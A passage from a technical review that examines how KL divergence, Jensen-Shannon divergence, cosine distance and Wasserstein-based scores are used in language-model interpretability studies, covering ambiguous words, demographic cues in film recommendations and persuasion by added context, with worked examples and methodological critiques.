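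The convergence is only partial. In GPT-2, the distance in the late layers is still more than twice that in the early layers, and in Qwen it rises again at the last layer, to 0.50. Scott and colleagues drew the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the profiles, so their significance tests between the groups are weaker evidence than the tiny p-values suggest.

### How the angle can shrink while KL grows

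The two measures respond to different parts of a change in the logits. Let z be the logits after the first sentence and z + d the logits after the second, so that dₜ is the change for token t. The softmax gives ln P(t) = zₜ − ln S, where S is the sum of exp(zₛ) over the vocabulary, and ln Q(t) = zₜ + dₜ − ln S′, where S′ is the same sum for the changed logits. The ratio S′/S equals Σ P(t) exp(dₜ). Subtracting ln Q(t) from ln P(t) and averaging over P therefore gives

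KL(P‖Q) = ln Σₜ P(t) exp(dₜ) − Σₜ P(t) dₜ

This is exact, and *JuDi* (2026) proves the same identity in a different notation. For small changes, exp(dₜ) is about 1 + dₜ + dₜ²/2. Write m for the average of d under P and s for the average of d². The first term is then about m + s/2 − m²/2. Subtracting the second term removes m and leaves

KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ (s − m²) = ½ Var_P(d)

For small changes, KL is half the variance of the logit change d, with each token weighted by its probability in the first distribution p. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) states this in matrix form, as ½ dᵀFd with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) shows that F gives zero for a vector whose entries are all equal. If every logit changes by the same amount, the change has no variance and the probabilities stay the same. A change to a very unlikely token adds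 little to KL, because the token has little weight. Cosine distance counts both kinds of change in full.

Suppose the first sentence ends in "bank" and the next token can only be "account", "manager" or "vole" (the bank vole is a small rodent). Their logits are (4, 4, 0), so their probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The table shows three ways the second sentence could change the logits.

| Logits after the second sentence | Cosine distance between logits | Half the variance | Exact KL (nats) |
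|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, −1): all three fall by 1 | 0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4, −1): only "vole" falls | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| (4.5, 3.5, 0): "account" gains on "manager" | 0.008 | 0.124 | 0.119 |

From the top row to the bottom, cosine distance falls by more than two thirds while KL rises from zero to 0.119. A network could do something similar across its layers. The middle layers might contain many differences between the two uses of "bank" that don't affect the next word. The late layers might remove those and add a smaller difference between likely continuations. The hidden states would then become more similar even as the predictions diverged. Scott and colleagues interpret their results similarly.

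TransformerLens, the software library used in the study, shifts the unembedding by default so that the logits average zero, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*. This changes the logits, and therefore the cosine distance between them, but not the probabilities. Two researchers who load the same model with different settings can get the same KL divergence but different cosine distances between logits.

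Cosine similarity has also done poorly in other work that compares layers. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) scores a model's reasoning effort by using JSD to compare each layer's prediction with the final one. When the researchers replaced JSD with the cosine similarity of hidden states, the score's correlations became much weaker and less stable, at 0.63 on one math contest and 0.17 on another.

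### Could sharper distributions explain the rise?

Longer logit vectors can also produce a large KL with a small cosine distance. Multiplying both sets of logits in the table's last row by 3 leaves the cosine distance at 0.008 but raises KL from 0.12 to 0.86 nats. Multiplying them by 10 raises KL to 4.3 nats. Larger logits put more of each distribution's probability on its top token, so a small disagreement about which token comes first becomes a large divergence. If the late layers only made the logits larger, KL would rise without any new difference between the two meanings.

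Some of this happens in any model that grows more certain towards the end. *interpreting GPT* plots GPT-2's logits after normalization, and the logit of the top token tends to increase steadily from layer to layer. But the lens could add much more if it omitted the final rescaling, which brings every hidden state to a standard length. In TransformerLens, this rescaling is off by default, according to the documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by U and applying the softmax, and do not mention rescaling.

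If the final normalization was left out, the late distributions were too sharp. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (StefanHex and TurnTrout, 2023) measured the length of hidden states in a range of models. In the largest GPT-2, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold, and in GPT-2 Small it grew faster than exponentially. The library's default settings merge the normalization's learned weights into the unembedding matrix U, so the step that remains does little except rescale the hidden state. Omitting it would multiply the logits by a factor that grows with depth, which would inflate KL in the late layers while leaving the cosine distances almost unchanged.

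The size of the GPT-2 values suggests that something like this happened. If the second distribution were uniform over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the KL divergence from any first distribution would be at most ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. An average of 16.45 nats means that the tokens likely after one sentence typically had far less than a uniform share of the probability after the other. Real predictions after the word "bank" seem unlikely to differ this much, because a comma or "and" could follow it in either meaning. The divergence for GPT-4's paraphrase in the previous section was lower, at 14.0 nats, even though it covered a whole response rather than a single token.

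The study's ablation experiment offers a weaker hint. When Scott and colleagues zeroed the residual stream at one layer in Llama, the KL divergence in the following layers fell by 95 to 100%, while the cosine distance between hidden states fell by only about 4 to 14%. Shorter hidden states would produce this result if the lens did not rescale them, but other explanations are possible. In GPT-2 and Qwen, however, both measures collapsed when an early layer was zeroed.

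Logit distance is a partial check because it doesn't depend on length. In GPT-2 it kept rising to the last layer. For words with a newer sense, it went from 0.101 to 0.290 to 0.410, while the distance between hidden states fell in the late layers. Sharper distributions cannot cause that, so the late differences in GPT-2 do seem to turn towards directions that affect the logits more. In the two larger models, logit distance fell in the late layers, from 0.65 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.71 to 0.61 in Qwen, so the only evidence that their predictions moved apart is KL. Logit distance gives each of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens the same weight as a likely one, so its fall neither refutes nor supports the KL result.

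With the rescaling in place, the KL divergence at the last layer should equal the one computed from the model's actual output. Scott and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could easily check whether the two match.

### Infinite values and the smoothing constant

Scott and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁰ to every probability to avoid dividing by zero. This keeps the ratio inside the logarithm from exceeding about 10¹⁰, so KL cannot exceed ln 10¹⁰, or 23.0 nats. When two distributions each put nearly all their probability on a different token, KL is close to this ceiling, and its value depends on the constant rather than on the model. A constant of 10⁻¹² would raise the ceiling to 27.6 nats. The late average in GPT-2 is 71% of the 23.0-nat ceiling, so the choice of constant probably influenced it.

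This kind of smoothing should also have prevented infinite values, yet they occurred, possibly because of 16-bit arithmetic. The smallest positive number in the common float16 format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to zero and has no effect. TransformerLens loads models in 32-bit precision by default but recommends 16-bit formats when memory runs out.

Scott and colleagues attribute the infinities to late distributions that put nearly all their probability on one token, and they dropped these values from the rankings. They point out that this makes the reported late ranks conservative, because the dropped values were the largest. They didn't need to drop them, because a ranking uses only the order of the values, and the infinite ones could have shared the top rank. Neither approach helps if the lens made the distributions too sharp, since that also raises the ranks of late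 layers. There is reason to suspect that it did, because the distributions put nearly all their probability on a single word after "bank".

Values may be missing from the GPT-2 results too. With 167 pairs and 12 layers, each measure should have 2,004 values, and the test on cosine distance is consistent with that number. The reported test on KL implies only about 1,116 values, the number that the 93 pairs of words with a newer sense would give across 12 layers. The shortfall could be a copying error, or many KL values may not have been finite.

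### The patching test

Scott and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the late hidden states affect the output. They wrote new sentences with the ambiguous word at the same position, which left 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model. They patched the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the source sentence. They had selected only pairs whose unpatched outputs overlapped by less than 40%.

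| Layers patched | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 34% | 28–34% | 23–24% |
| Middle | 77–79% | 73–78% | 66–69% |
| Late | 96–97% | 95–96% | 95% |

They also divided the patched output's KL divergence from the original output by its KL divergence from the source sentence's output. In late layers of GPT-2, the median ratio was between 820 and 1,033. At a ratio of 1,000, a patched output that is 3 nats from the original output is only 0.003 nats from the source sentence's output.

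The architecture almost guarantees the late results, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that a small angle can hide an important difference. The next-token distribution depends only on the last layer's hidden state at that position, so replacing it with the source sentence's state reproduces that sentence's prediction exactly, whatever the cosine distance between the two states. If the state is replaced a few layers earlier, the model has only a few attention steps left to bring in information from the unchanged words. Any two prompts with different outputs would therefore show high overlap in the late layers, even if they contained no ambiguous words.

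The middle layers are more informative. A swap there already moved most of the top ten, so the hidden state at the word contained much of the context that the prediction depends on. The remaining difference presumably came from other words in the sentence, which later layers still use. We can tell from this when the context reaches the word, but not whether the late KL values are the right size.

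### Is the difference one of meaning?

The screening limits what these profiles can show about meaning. Scott and colleagues included a pair only if the KL divergence between its next-token distributions exceeded 0.5 nats. This selection should force the profiles to end high, whereas the selection in the study of garbled prompts forced them to end low. However, a threshold of 0.5 is much too low to explain an average of 16.

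The threshold doesn't seem to have applied at the ambiguous word. The pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" passed for all three models. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "pen" its input is the same in both sentences. Its hidden states are therefore identical at every layer, and both cosine distance and KL are zero. The pairs for "cast" and "crane" have the same problem. All three pairs can have passed only if the researchers compared predictions at a later position, perhaps the end of the sentence.

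Even where the earlier text differs, it often doesn't settle the ambiguous word's meaning. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has processed only "The bank" when it reaches that word. Other pairs change the word's grammatical role along with its meaning. After "He will box", the model predicts an opponent, and after "Put it in the box", it predicts the end of the sentence or an adverb. The difference in grammar alone would make the next-token distributions differ.

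As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". They did this only for Llama, using only cosine distance. The median distances in early, middle and late layers were 0.113, 0.223 and 0.190 for the reordered words, and 0.483, 0.546 and 0.482 for the homonyms. The reordered words were much closer, so word order alone does not explain the distances between homonyms. But the reordered sentences share nearly all their words, while the homonym sentences share few, so the gap could reflect different surrounding words rather than different meanings.

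The control's distance also rises and then falls, dropping by 15% from the middle layers to the late ones, compared with 12% for the homonyms. Late convergence therefore appears even when no word changes meaning, and may be a general property of Llama's hidden states. Hidden states in language models often share a large common component that makes the angle between any two of them small, and the strength of this component varies by layer. Scott and colleagues did not subtract a baseline to correct for it. They argue that earlier work found it strongest in the middle layers, where it would reduce the measured distances.

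A better baseline would be the same word with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences. The study's list of candidate sentences includes "Use a ruler to measure the length" and "Draw a line with a straight ruler", as well as a sentence about a ruler who governs a kingdom. If the profiles for the two measuring rulers differed nearly as much as those for a measuring ruler and a king, the profiles would mostly reflect context in general rather than the word's meaning.

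Tighter sentence pairs would also help. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) uses pairs like "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", which differ only in a single word that comes before the ambiguous one and settles its meaning. Its English data set has 672 such pairs, with people's judgments of how closely the two meanings are related. Researchers could use these graded judgments to test at each layer whether cosine distance or KL divergence better tracks the difference in meaning that people perceive.

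## Conversations with and without demographic cues

The sentence pairs for ambiguous words often differed in more than the meaning of one word. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yueru Yan, Siqi Wu and Thai Le (2026) matched their prompts more closely. They compared conversations on the same topics with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, and ended each conversation with the same request for five films. They used JSD to find the layers through which the hints change the answer.

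### The conversations

GPT-4o wrote matched conversations for 50 scenarios, each with five turns of user and assistant. In the cued version, every user turn contained one hint, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the phrase "no cap" or a playground game. In the neutral version, filler without such associations replaced the hint. Each assistant turn kept the same topic in both versions, and neither version named the user's group. The nine cued conditions covered three racial groups (Black, Asian, White), two genders (male, female) and four age groups (child, adolescent, adult, older adult). Five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4) received the resulting 450 pairs. The final request was for film titles and years only, one film per line, and the models always generated the most likely next token.

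The researchers measured the change in recommendations in two ways. For the semantic distance, they looked up plot summaries of the five films, turned the combined text into a vector, and took one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors for the cued and neutral answers. For the tag rate, GPT-4o labelled each film as associated with a group or as neutral. The score was the share of the five films with the cued group's label, minus the same share in the neutral answer. One of the researchers relabelled 90 films without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with them 93% of the time for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age.

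At least one of the two measures shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and condition. The significance threshold was 5% without correction for multiple tests, so about four combinations would have passed by chance if the cues had no effect. Black and child cues shifted the recommendations of all five models, and White cues shifted none.

### Scoring a patch with JSD

Yan, Wu and Le used activation patching to find the layers involved. One layer at a time, they took the last token's hidden state between the attention step and the MLP in the cued run and inserted it into the neutral run. Each run gives a next-token distribution. The next token should be the first piece of the first film's title, because the request allows only titles and years.

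The JSD between the cued and the neutral distribution, D, is the difference that the patch has to bridge. The JSD between the patched and the cued distribution is what remains of it. The score, called the normalized indirect effect, is

NIE = 1 − JSD(P_patched, P_cued) / (D + 0.005)

with negative values set to zero. If D is 0.20 nats and the patch leaves 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.05/0.205, or about 0.76.

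The patched output has come only halfway to the cued output when measured by the square root of JSD, which is a proper distance, since √0.05 is half of √0.20. JSD itself falls by three quarters because it grows roughly with the square of a small difference.

The constant 0.005 prevents division by a number close to zero, but it also raises the score of patches that do nothing. Such a patch removes none of D, so its score is 0.005/(D + 0.005), which is 0.02 when D is 0.20, 0.50 when D is 0.005, and 0.83 when D is 0.001. The constant doesn't change the order of the layers within a pair. But in a condition where the conversations barely differ, a high average score may come from the constant rather than from the patches.

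Setting negative values to zero also raises averages. If patching a layer gives a score of 0.4 in half the pairs and −0.4 in the other half, the layer's average score is 0.2 instead of zero. The paper also caps the score at 1 to handle patches that overshoot the cued output, but the cap never applies because JSD cannot be negative. An overshoot increases the remaining JSD and lowers the score.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports the JSD between the patched and the clean run without dividing by D, along with a second score called the margin recovery ratio. A JSD of 0.05 after patching is good if the runs started 0.20 apart but poor if they started 0.06 apart. Dividing by D removes this ambiguity and gives every pair a similar weight in the average, including pairs in which the cues had little effect.

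### Would another divergence pick other layers?

Yan, Wu and Le chose JSD over KL because JSD is symmetric, bounded and stable, and stability matters most for film titles. Suppose the first token of a title has a probability of 0.1 after the cued conversation and one in a million after the neutral one. That token adds 1.15 nats to the KL divergence of the cued distribution from the neutral one. If its probability after the neutral conversation were one in a billion, it would add 1.84 nats. In both cases, the token adds 0.035 nats to JSD.

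In the high-divergence samples, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the JSD. This is partly inevitable, because a token can contribute at most ln 2 times its average probability under the two prompts. If 20 tokens hold 95% of the probability, the others together contribute at most 0.035 nats, which is less than a tenth of any JSD above 0.35. The tokens themselves are more informative than their share of the JSD. They were the first pieces of titles associated with the cued group, not common function words, so JSD reflected a change in the films in these samples.

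The researchers also ranked the layers using symmetric KL (which combines both directions) and total variation. Between 7 and 9 of the top 10 layers stayed the same. In a 32-layer model such as Llama-3-8B, two random sets of ten layers would share about three. The agreement is therefore well above chance, and the choice among these three divergences matters little here.

The check is narrow, however, because all three measures are f-divergences, which ignore similarity between tokens, and all three were applied to the same patched runs. If scores rise with depth, any sensible divergence will rank the last layers highest.

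### Why late layers have an advantage

We would expect such a rise because, as with the ambiguous words, replacing the last token's whole state in the final layer reproduces the other prompt's output exactly. The score there is therefore 1 whatever the two conversations contain, and the same effect partly raises the scores in the layers just before it.

How early this advantage begins depends on the task. Yao Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, patched the base version of Llama-3-8B on three-digit additions. Replacing the last token's state with the state from another problem never transferred that problem's answer at layers up to 16, and always did at layers 17 to 32. In such a case, sixteen layers would all score close to 1, and tiny differences would decide which ten rank highest.

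In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), the change came much later. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer a question without using a certain word, then patched in states from a run without the ban. Where the model had avoided the word, patching any of the first 18 of its 28 layers changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. Patching three layers from the end raised it by at most 0.07, compared with 0.24 in the second-to-last layer and 0.38 in the last. Up to that point, the model could evidently still get information about the ban from other positions.

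*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching a state from the cued run into the neutral run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the cued behaviour. Testing whether it is necessary would require patching in the other direction. A late state also contains the results of all earlier layers, so a high score at layer 28 means that the effect of the cues has reached the last token by then, but it may have arrived at layer 15.

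Yan, Wu and Le did not get the same ranking in every condition, though. For the experiments with two kinds of cue, they merged the top-ten lists of all the conditions involved, for example the three race lists and the two gender lists. If every list had contained the last ten layers, the merged list would have had ten entries. The merged lists had between 12 and 26, depending on the model and the pair of cues. A total of 12 is close to what we would expect if the late layers always ranked highest, but a total of 26 could mean that different cues act through different layers, or that the rankings are noisy.

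A detail of the code could also explain the variation. In common implementations of these models, the MLP reads a normalized copy of the hidden state, and its output is added to the original state. When the researchers later removed cue directions from the model, they intervened at the input to that normalization. If they patched there too, the change may have reached only the MLP, leaving the state to which its output is added as it was in the neutral run. That would greatly reduce the late layers' advantage. The score at the final layer would show whether this happened, because it must be 1 if the patch replaced the whole state.

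A fairer way to locate the effect would be to measure how much the score rises from one layer to the next, or to patch only what a single component adds. Rana patched each layer's attention output separately. The probability never changed by more than 0.10, so no single layer's attention output accounted for most of the effect.

### Which pairs and which token count

Before averaging the scores for each model and condition, Yan, Wu and Le dropped the 20 of 50 pairs whose D fell below the 40th percentile. They reasoned soundly that a patch cannot recover a difference that doesn't exist. The cutoff also removes many of the pairs in which the constant 0.005 would distort the score.

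But the threshold is relative, so it keeps 30 pairs even if the cues had almost no effect on any of them, as may have happened with the White cues, and drops 20 even if all 50 differ clearly. The layer ranking is also based only on the 30 pairs with the larger first-token shifts, although the researchers used those layers to study all 50.

An absolute threshold could be based on the model's numerical noise. Rana found that processing the same prompt in different batches with 16-bit numbers changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18. If two tokens share all the probability, a shift of 0.18 in one of them, from 0.41 to 0.59, gives a JSD of 0.016 nats. A pair with a D below that might differ only because of noise. Rana's figures are for another model, but the film study also used 16-bit numbers. Repeating a few neutral runs in different batches would give the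 right threshold for each of its models.

The score also depends entirely on the first output token. This saves a lot of computation, because 450 pairs and 32 layers already require 14,400 patched runs, and generating five titles in each would multiply the work. But the first token gives information only about the first film, so if both lists start with the same film and then differ completely, D can be close to zero and the filter may discard the pair.

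Instruction-tuned models can also start answers in a nearly fixed way. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. If two prompts both give the same token 0.995, their JSD is at most 0.0035 nats, and a patch with no effect would score at least 0.59. A film list that always begins with "1." would cause the same problem. Asking for bare titles was a good precaution, and the inspected samples show that it worked at least where the divergence was high.

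Some differences may appear only after the first few tokens. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, compared answers to ordinary questions with answers under a trivial rule, such as a ban on commas. In Llama-3.1-8B, the JSD averaged 0.54 over the first three tokens and 0.98 over the next seven, apparently in bits, where the maximum is 1. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78. These figures come from only ten comparisons per model. Part of the rise is also mechanical, because once the wording of two answers differs, their later tokens follow different text. To avoid this, researchers can follow both prompts with the same partial answer and add up the divergences along it, as in the studies of garbled prompts.

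### What the selected layers predict

Yan, Wu and Le used JSD only to choose the layers. To predict the change in recommendations, they took the difference between the cued and neutral hidden states at the last token, measured its length, and divided that length by the length of the hidden state for the film request alone. They averaged this activation difference over the top ten layers and correlated it with each measure of change across the 50 pairs.

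| Cue | Correlation with semantic distance | Correlation with tag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| White | at most 0.34 | 0.18 in the one model with enough data |

The ranges cover the five models. The highest correlation was 0.87, for semantic distance with Asian cues in Llama. Across all 45 combinations, the correlation tended to be stronger where the recommendations had shifted more (a rank correlation of 0.54). A weak correlation is expected where the recommendations shifted less, because there was little systematic change to predict.

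The two measures can also give different results. With male cues in Mistral, the activation difference correlated at 0.37 with semantic distance but at −0.16 with the tag rate. The films changed, but not towards those labelled as male.

If many of the selected layers are late, part of the correlation is expected, because a late hidden state largely determines the first token, which largely determines the first film. Correlating D itself with the change in recommendations would show how much the activation difference adds to the information already in the output.

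Removing the activation difference gives stronger evidence that it matters. For each kind of cue, the researchers averaged the difference over many pairs to get a direction, then suppressed that direction in only the two highest-ranked layers for that cue while the model wrote its answer. In Qwen3-8B, with race and age cues together, this lowered the share of race-tagged films by 0.13, or about two films across three lists. Suppressing a random direction changed the share by 0.001. But the share of age-tagged films also fell by 0.10, so the direction was not specific to race in that case. The targeted tags fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model and target, and in three of those seven the other kind of tag stayed the same.

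### Two kinds of cue at once

Yan, Wu and Le also combined two kinds of cue, such as race and gender, in four-turn conversations with two hints of each kind. For comparison, they replaced one kind with neutral filler. In the three models analysed, the semantic distance for the combined cues was 28 to 38% smaller than the sum of the distances for each kind alone, so they conclude that the cues' effects are less than additive.

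A simpler explanation may be that adding the single-cue distances counts a baseline twice. Any change to a conversation may alter a few films, even without a demographic cue. Suppose such changes alone produce a semantic distance of 0.15 and each of two kinds of cue adds 0.10. The single-cue distances are then 0.25 each and sum to 0.50, while the combined distance is 0.35. The combined distance is 30% below the sum, even though the effects of the cues are perfectly additive.

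The tag rates are consistent with this explanation. The researchers analyzed them with a test that corrects for the neutral answer. For the first kind of cue in each pair, the average departure from additivity was −0.0007, and none of 90 comparisons was significant. This is not decisive, because gender cues would be unlikely to change the number of race-tagged films anyway. A better test would subtract the typical distance between two neutral conversations from every score.

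### Demographic cue or topic?

A mention of Kwanzaa suggests something about the user, but it also brings up holidays, family and Black culture. A model could recommend related films just by staying on topic, without inferring anything about the user. Yan, Wu and Le acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two explanations.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that the topic matters more. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to recorded conversations with users who had stated their age, gender and other details. The table shows the average difference between Gemma 3 12B's salary recommendations for two users.

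| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A change of topic added about $180 to the difference, and a change of group added between $3 and $14. Most of the difference remained even when topic and group were both the same, so the broad topic labels also left much of the variation unexplained. These conversations rarely contained cues as strong as a Kwanzaa celebration in one turn and another cue in the next, so the results don't show that strong cues have no effect on the models. But they make it risky to treat a high JSD between a cued and a neutral conversation as evidence that the model has identified the user's group.

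The White cues are a partial control because they also added content to the conversation but did not shift the recommendations significantly in any model. Added content alone is therefore not enough to shift them. However, the films these models recommend by default may already be close to what the White cues would suggest. A more direct control would replace the cues with equally specific details that reveal little about race, gender or age, such as a broken dishwasher or a delayed train. The JSD between those conversations and the neutral ones would be a baseline that the divergence for the demographic cues should exceed.

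## A question asked with and without added context

The hints in the film study ran through whole conversations. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, added only a single sentence, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz.", before a question about Slovenia's capital. They used a KL divergence to measure how much the model's answer changed. Several later scores build on this measure or try to correct it.

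### Persuasion and susceptibility

The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = KL( P(A | c, q) ‖ P(A | q) )

where A is the answer. The score is zero if the context changes nothing. If the context raises the probability of "Oz" from 0.001 to 0.9 and leaves the other answers in their old proportions, the score is 5.9 nats.

Averaging the persuasion score over many contexts gives the question's susceptibility score:

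χ(q) = Σ_c P(c) ψ(c, q)

A question has a low susceptibility if the model gives much the same answer whatever sentence comes first. To see what this average measures, write out the KL divergence and combine P(c) and P(a | c, q) into the joint probability of context and answer:

χ(q) = Σ P(a, c | q) ln( P(a, c | q) / (P(a | q) P(c)) )

This is the mutual information between context and answer, which is the average amount by which learning the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It therefore can't exceed the entropy of the answer. With two equally likely contexts, it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between their answer distributions.

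The derivation works only if P(A | q) is the average of the answer distributions over all the contexts, which is how Du and colleagues define it. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies the same KL divergence to retrieved documents, seems to use the model's answer distribution for the bare question instead, but still equates the average divergence with mutual information.

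Scores measured from the average answer can differ greatly from scores measured from the answer to the bare question. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a bare question with probability 0.9. One context leaves this at 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Each context scores 0.37 nats when measured from that average, so the question's susceptibility, which is the mean score, is also 0.37. The contexts score 0 and 1.76 nats when measured from the bare question, with a mean of 0.88. The extra 0.51 nats is the divergence of the average answer from the bare one. In the extreme case, every context names the same false capital and the model always gives it as the answer. The susceptibility is then zero because the answer is the same with every context, even though every context changed it from the bare answer.

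### Which contexts and questions scored high

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital" and "official language", from the YAGO knowledge graph. For each relation they collected 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and wrote 600 contexts. A third of these were plain statements, a third were assertive ("definitely") and a third were negated. They tested open and yes-or-no questions on six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the next-token distribution in place of the full answer.

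Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question scored significantly higher than contexts that didn't, which is a minimum requirement for a score of this kind. This held for 95 to 100% of relations with open questions and 83 to 100% with yes-or-no questions, depending on the model. Assertive wording raised the score for most yes-or-no questions but few open ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, negation changed the score for 88% of relations with yes-or-no questions and 74% with open ones, though not always in the same direction.

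Du and colleagues expected entities that appeared in a model's training data to be less susceptible. In the same model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the rank correlation was only −0.23. The smallest model showed no difference between real and invented entities, perhaps because it had learned little about either.

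The researchers also tested whether persuasion scores were higher when the context changed the model's answer. For open questions, contexts that changed the model's answer to match their own had significantly higher scores than the rest in 59% of relations. For yes-or-no questions, this was true in only 34%.

### A divergence has no direction

The low figure for yes-or-no questions is less surprising given that a context can also raise the KL divergence by making the model more confident in its original answer. That answer was "yes" for all these questions, and Du and colleagues suggest that some contexts may have had only this effect. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.6 without added context. A context that raises it to 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.46 nats, while one that lowers it to 0.2, which reverses the answer, gives only 0.33.

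Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, object to the persuasion score mainly because it is a KL divergence, which measures how far a context moves the answer distribution but not which answer it favors. In their example, a model chooses among German, English, French and Tagalog as the official language of Austria, initially giving each a probability of 0.25. One context raises the probability of German to 1, and another does the same for English. Both contexts score ln 4, or 1.39 nats, although only the first leads to the right answer.

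*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) redefines the persuasion score as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's beliefs before and after a persuasive text. This divergence is symmetric, and it wouldn't distinguish the two contexts in the Austrian example, since both would score 0.38 nats.

Nguyen and colleagues instead have the researcher choose a target distribution σ, and measure how much closer the context brings the model to it:

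TPS = W( P(A | q), σ ) − W( P(A | c, q), σ )

TPS stands for targeted persuasion score, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving one distribution to the other. Here P(A | q) is the answer to the bare question. If σ puts all its probability on one answer t, there is only one possible plan, which is to move everything to t. The distance is then just the average cost of the model's answers:

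W( P, σ ) = Σₐ P(a) c(a, t)

In the basic version of the score, every wrong answer is at a distance of 1 from the target, so the model's distance from the target is 1 − P(t). With German as the target, the model starts at a distance of 0.75. If it becomes certain of German, the distance falls to 0 and the score is 0.75. If it becomes certain of English, the distance rises to 1 and the score is −0.25. The basic score is therefore the change in the target's probability, and the Wasserstein distance adds information only when some wrong answers are closer to the target than others.

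Which score to use depends on whether the researcher has a hypothesis. A targeted score is better for testing whether a false statement makes a model answer "Tagalog", because a KL divergence would mix the expected change with all the others. KL divergence is better for searching thousands of contexts for anything that affects the model, because it doesn't require a target. For example, if a context moved all the probability of English to French, the basic score for German would be zero, but the KL divergence would be 0.35 nats. KL divergence would also detect refusals, answers in another language and other changes that nobody had thought to look for. A researcher can reasonably search with KL and then test the findings on new questions with a targeted score.

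Researchers can also record the direction of a change in the answer separately. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) repeats the same context many times and computes the KL divergence between the next-token distributions at different numbers of repetitions. The divergence eventually levels off, so further repetition adds little. The study uses separate labels for changes from wrong to correct, from correct to wrong, and from one wrong answer to another, which the divergence cannot distinguish.

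### What the targeted score found

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the basic score on 500 questions about official languages, each with a false context, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The score was generally higher when the model's most likely answer switched to the one in the context. It was sometimes also high when the answer did not switch, because the context had still raised the probability of the answer in the context.

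In a test of graded penalties, the model had to choose among four dictionary definitions of a word, with and without an example sentence. The penalty for a wrong definition was its cosine distance from the target in an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors. Across 100 words, the score for the intended sense was significantly positive in all but 31 of 400 cases.

The score for "beginning" depends heavily on the costs used. Sentences that used the word to mean "the act of starting something" raised that definition's probability by 0.994 on average, but the score with graded costs was only 0.042. For "serving to begin", the average rise was 0.972 and the score was 0.947. The embedding model evidently placed the first definition very close to the one the model had originally preferred and the second far away, though few people would judge the difference in meaning to be that great.

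In a larger experiment, the model rated 1,000 films from 0 to 9 after reading up to ten synthetic reviews. The cost was the difference between two ratings divided by 9, so for a target of 9, the score is the rise in the average rating divided by 9. One or a few negative reviews lowered the ratings of well-rated films more than the same number of positive reviews raised the ratings of poorly rated films. This gap disappeared as the number of reviews grew.

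Nguyen and colleagues suggest that negative information may be more persuasive, but the films' starting ratings could also explain the gap. If the well-rated films started at an average of 8 and the poorly rated ones at 4, the highest possible scores would be 0.89 and 0.56. Dividing each score by its maximum would show whether negative reviews have more influence.

Another weakness of the paper's cost function is that it assigns zero cost to moving probability on anything other than a rating. If a model rated a film 3 without reviews but refused to rate it with them, its distance would fall from 0.67 to 0, and it would count as completely persuaded. Researchers should either give non-rating answers the maximum cost or report their probability separately.

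The team also hid one negative review among nine positive ones and varied its position. In Qwen models of four sizes, the negative review lowered the score more at the beginning or end than in the middle. The most likely rating did not show this pattern because, unlike the score, it does not use the whole distribution. The researchers present this as an advantage of their score, but with a target at either end of the scale, the average rating would have shown the same pattern without a transport distance.

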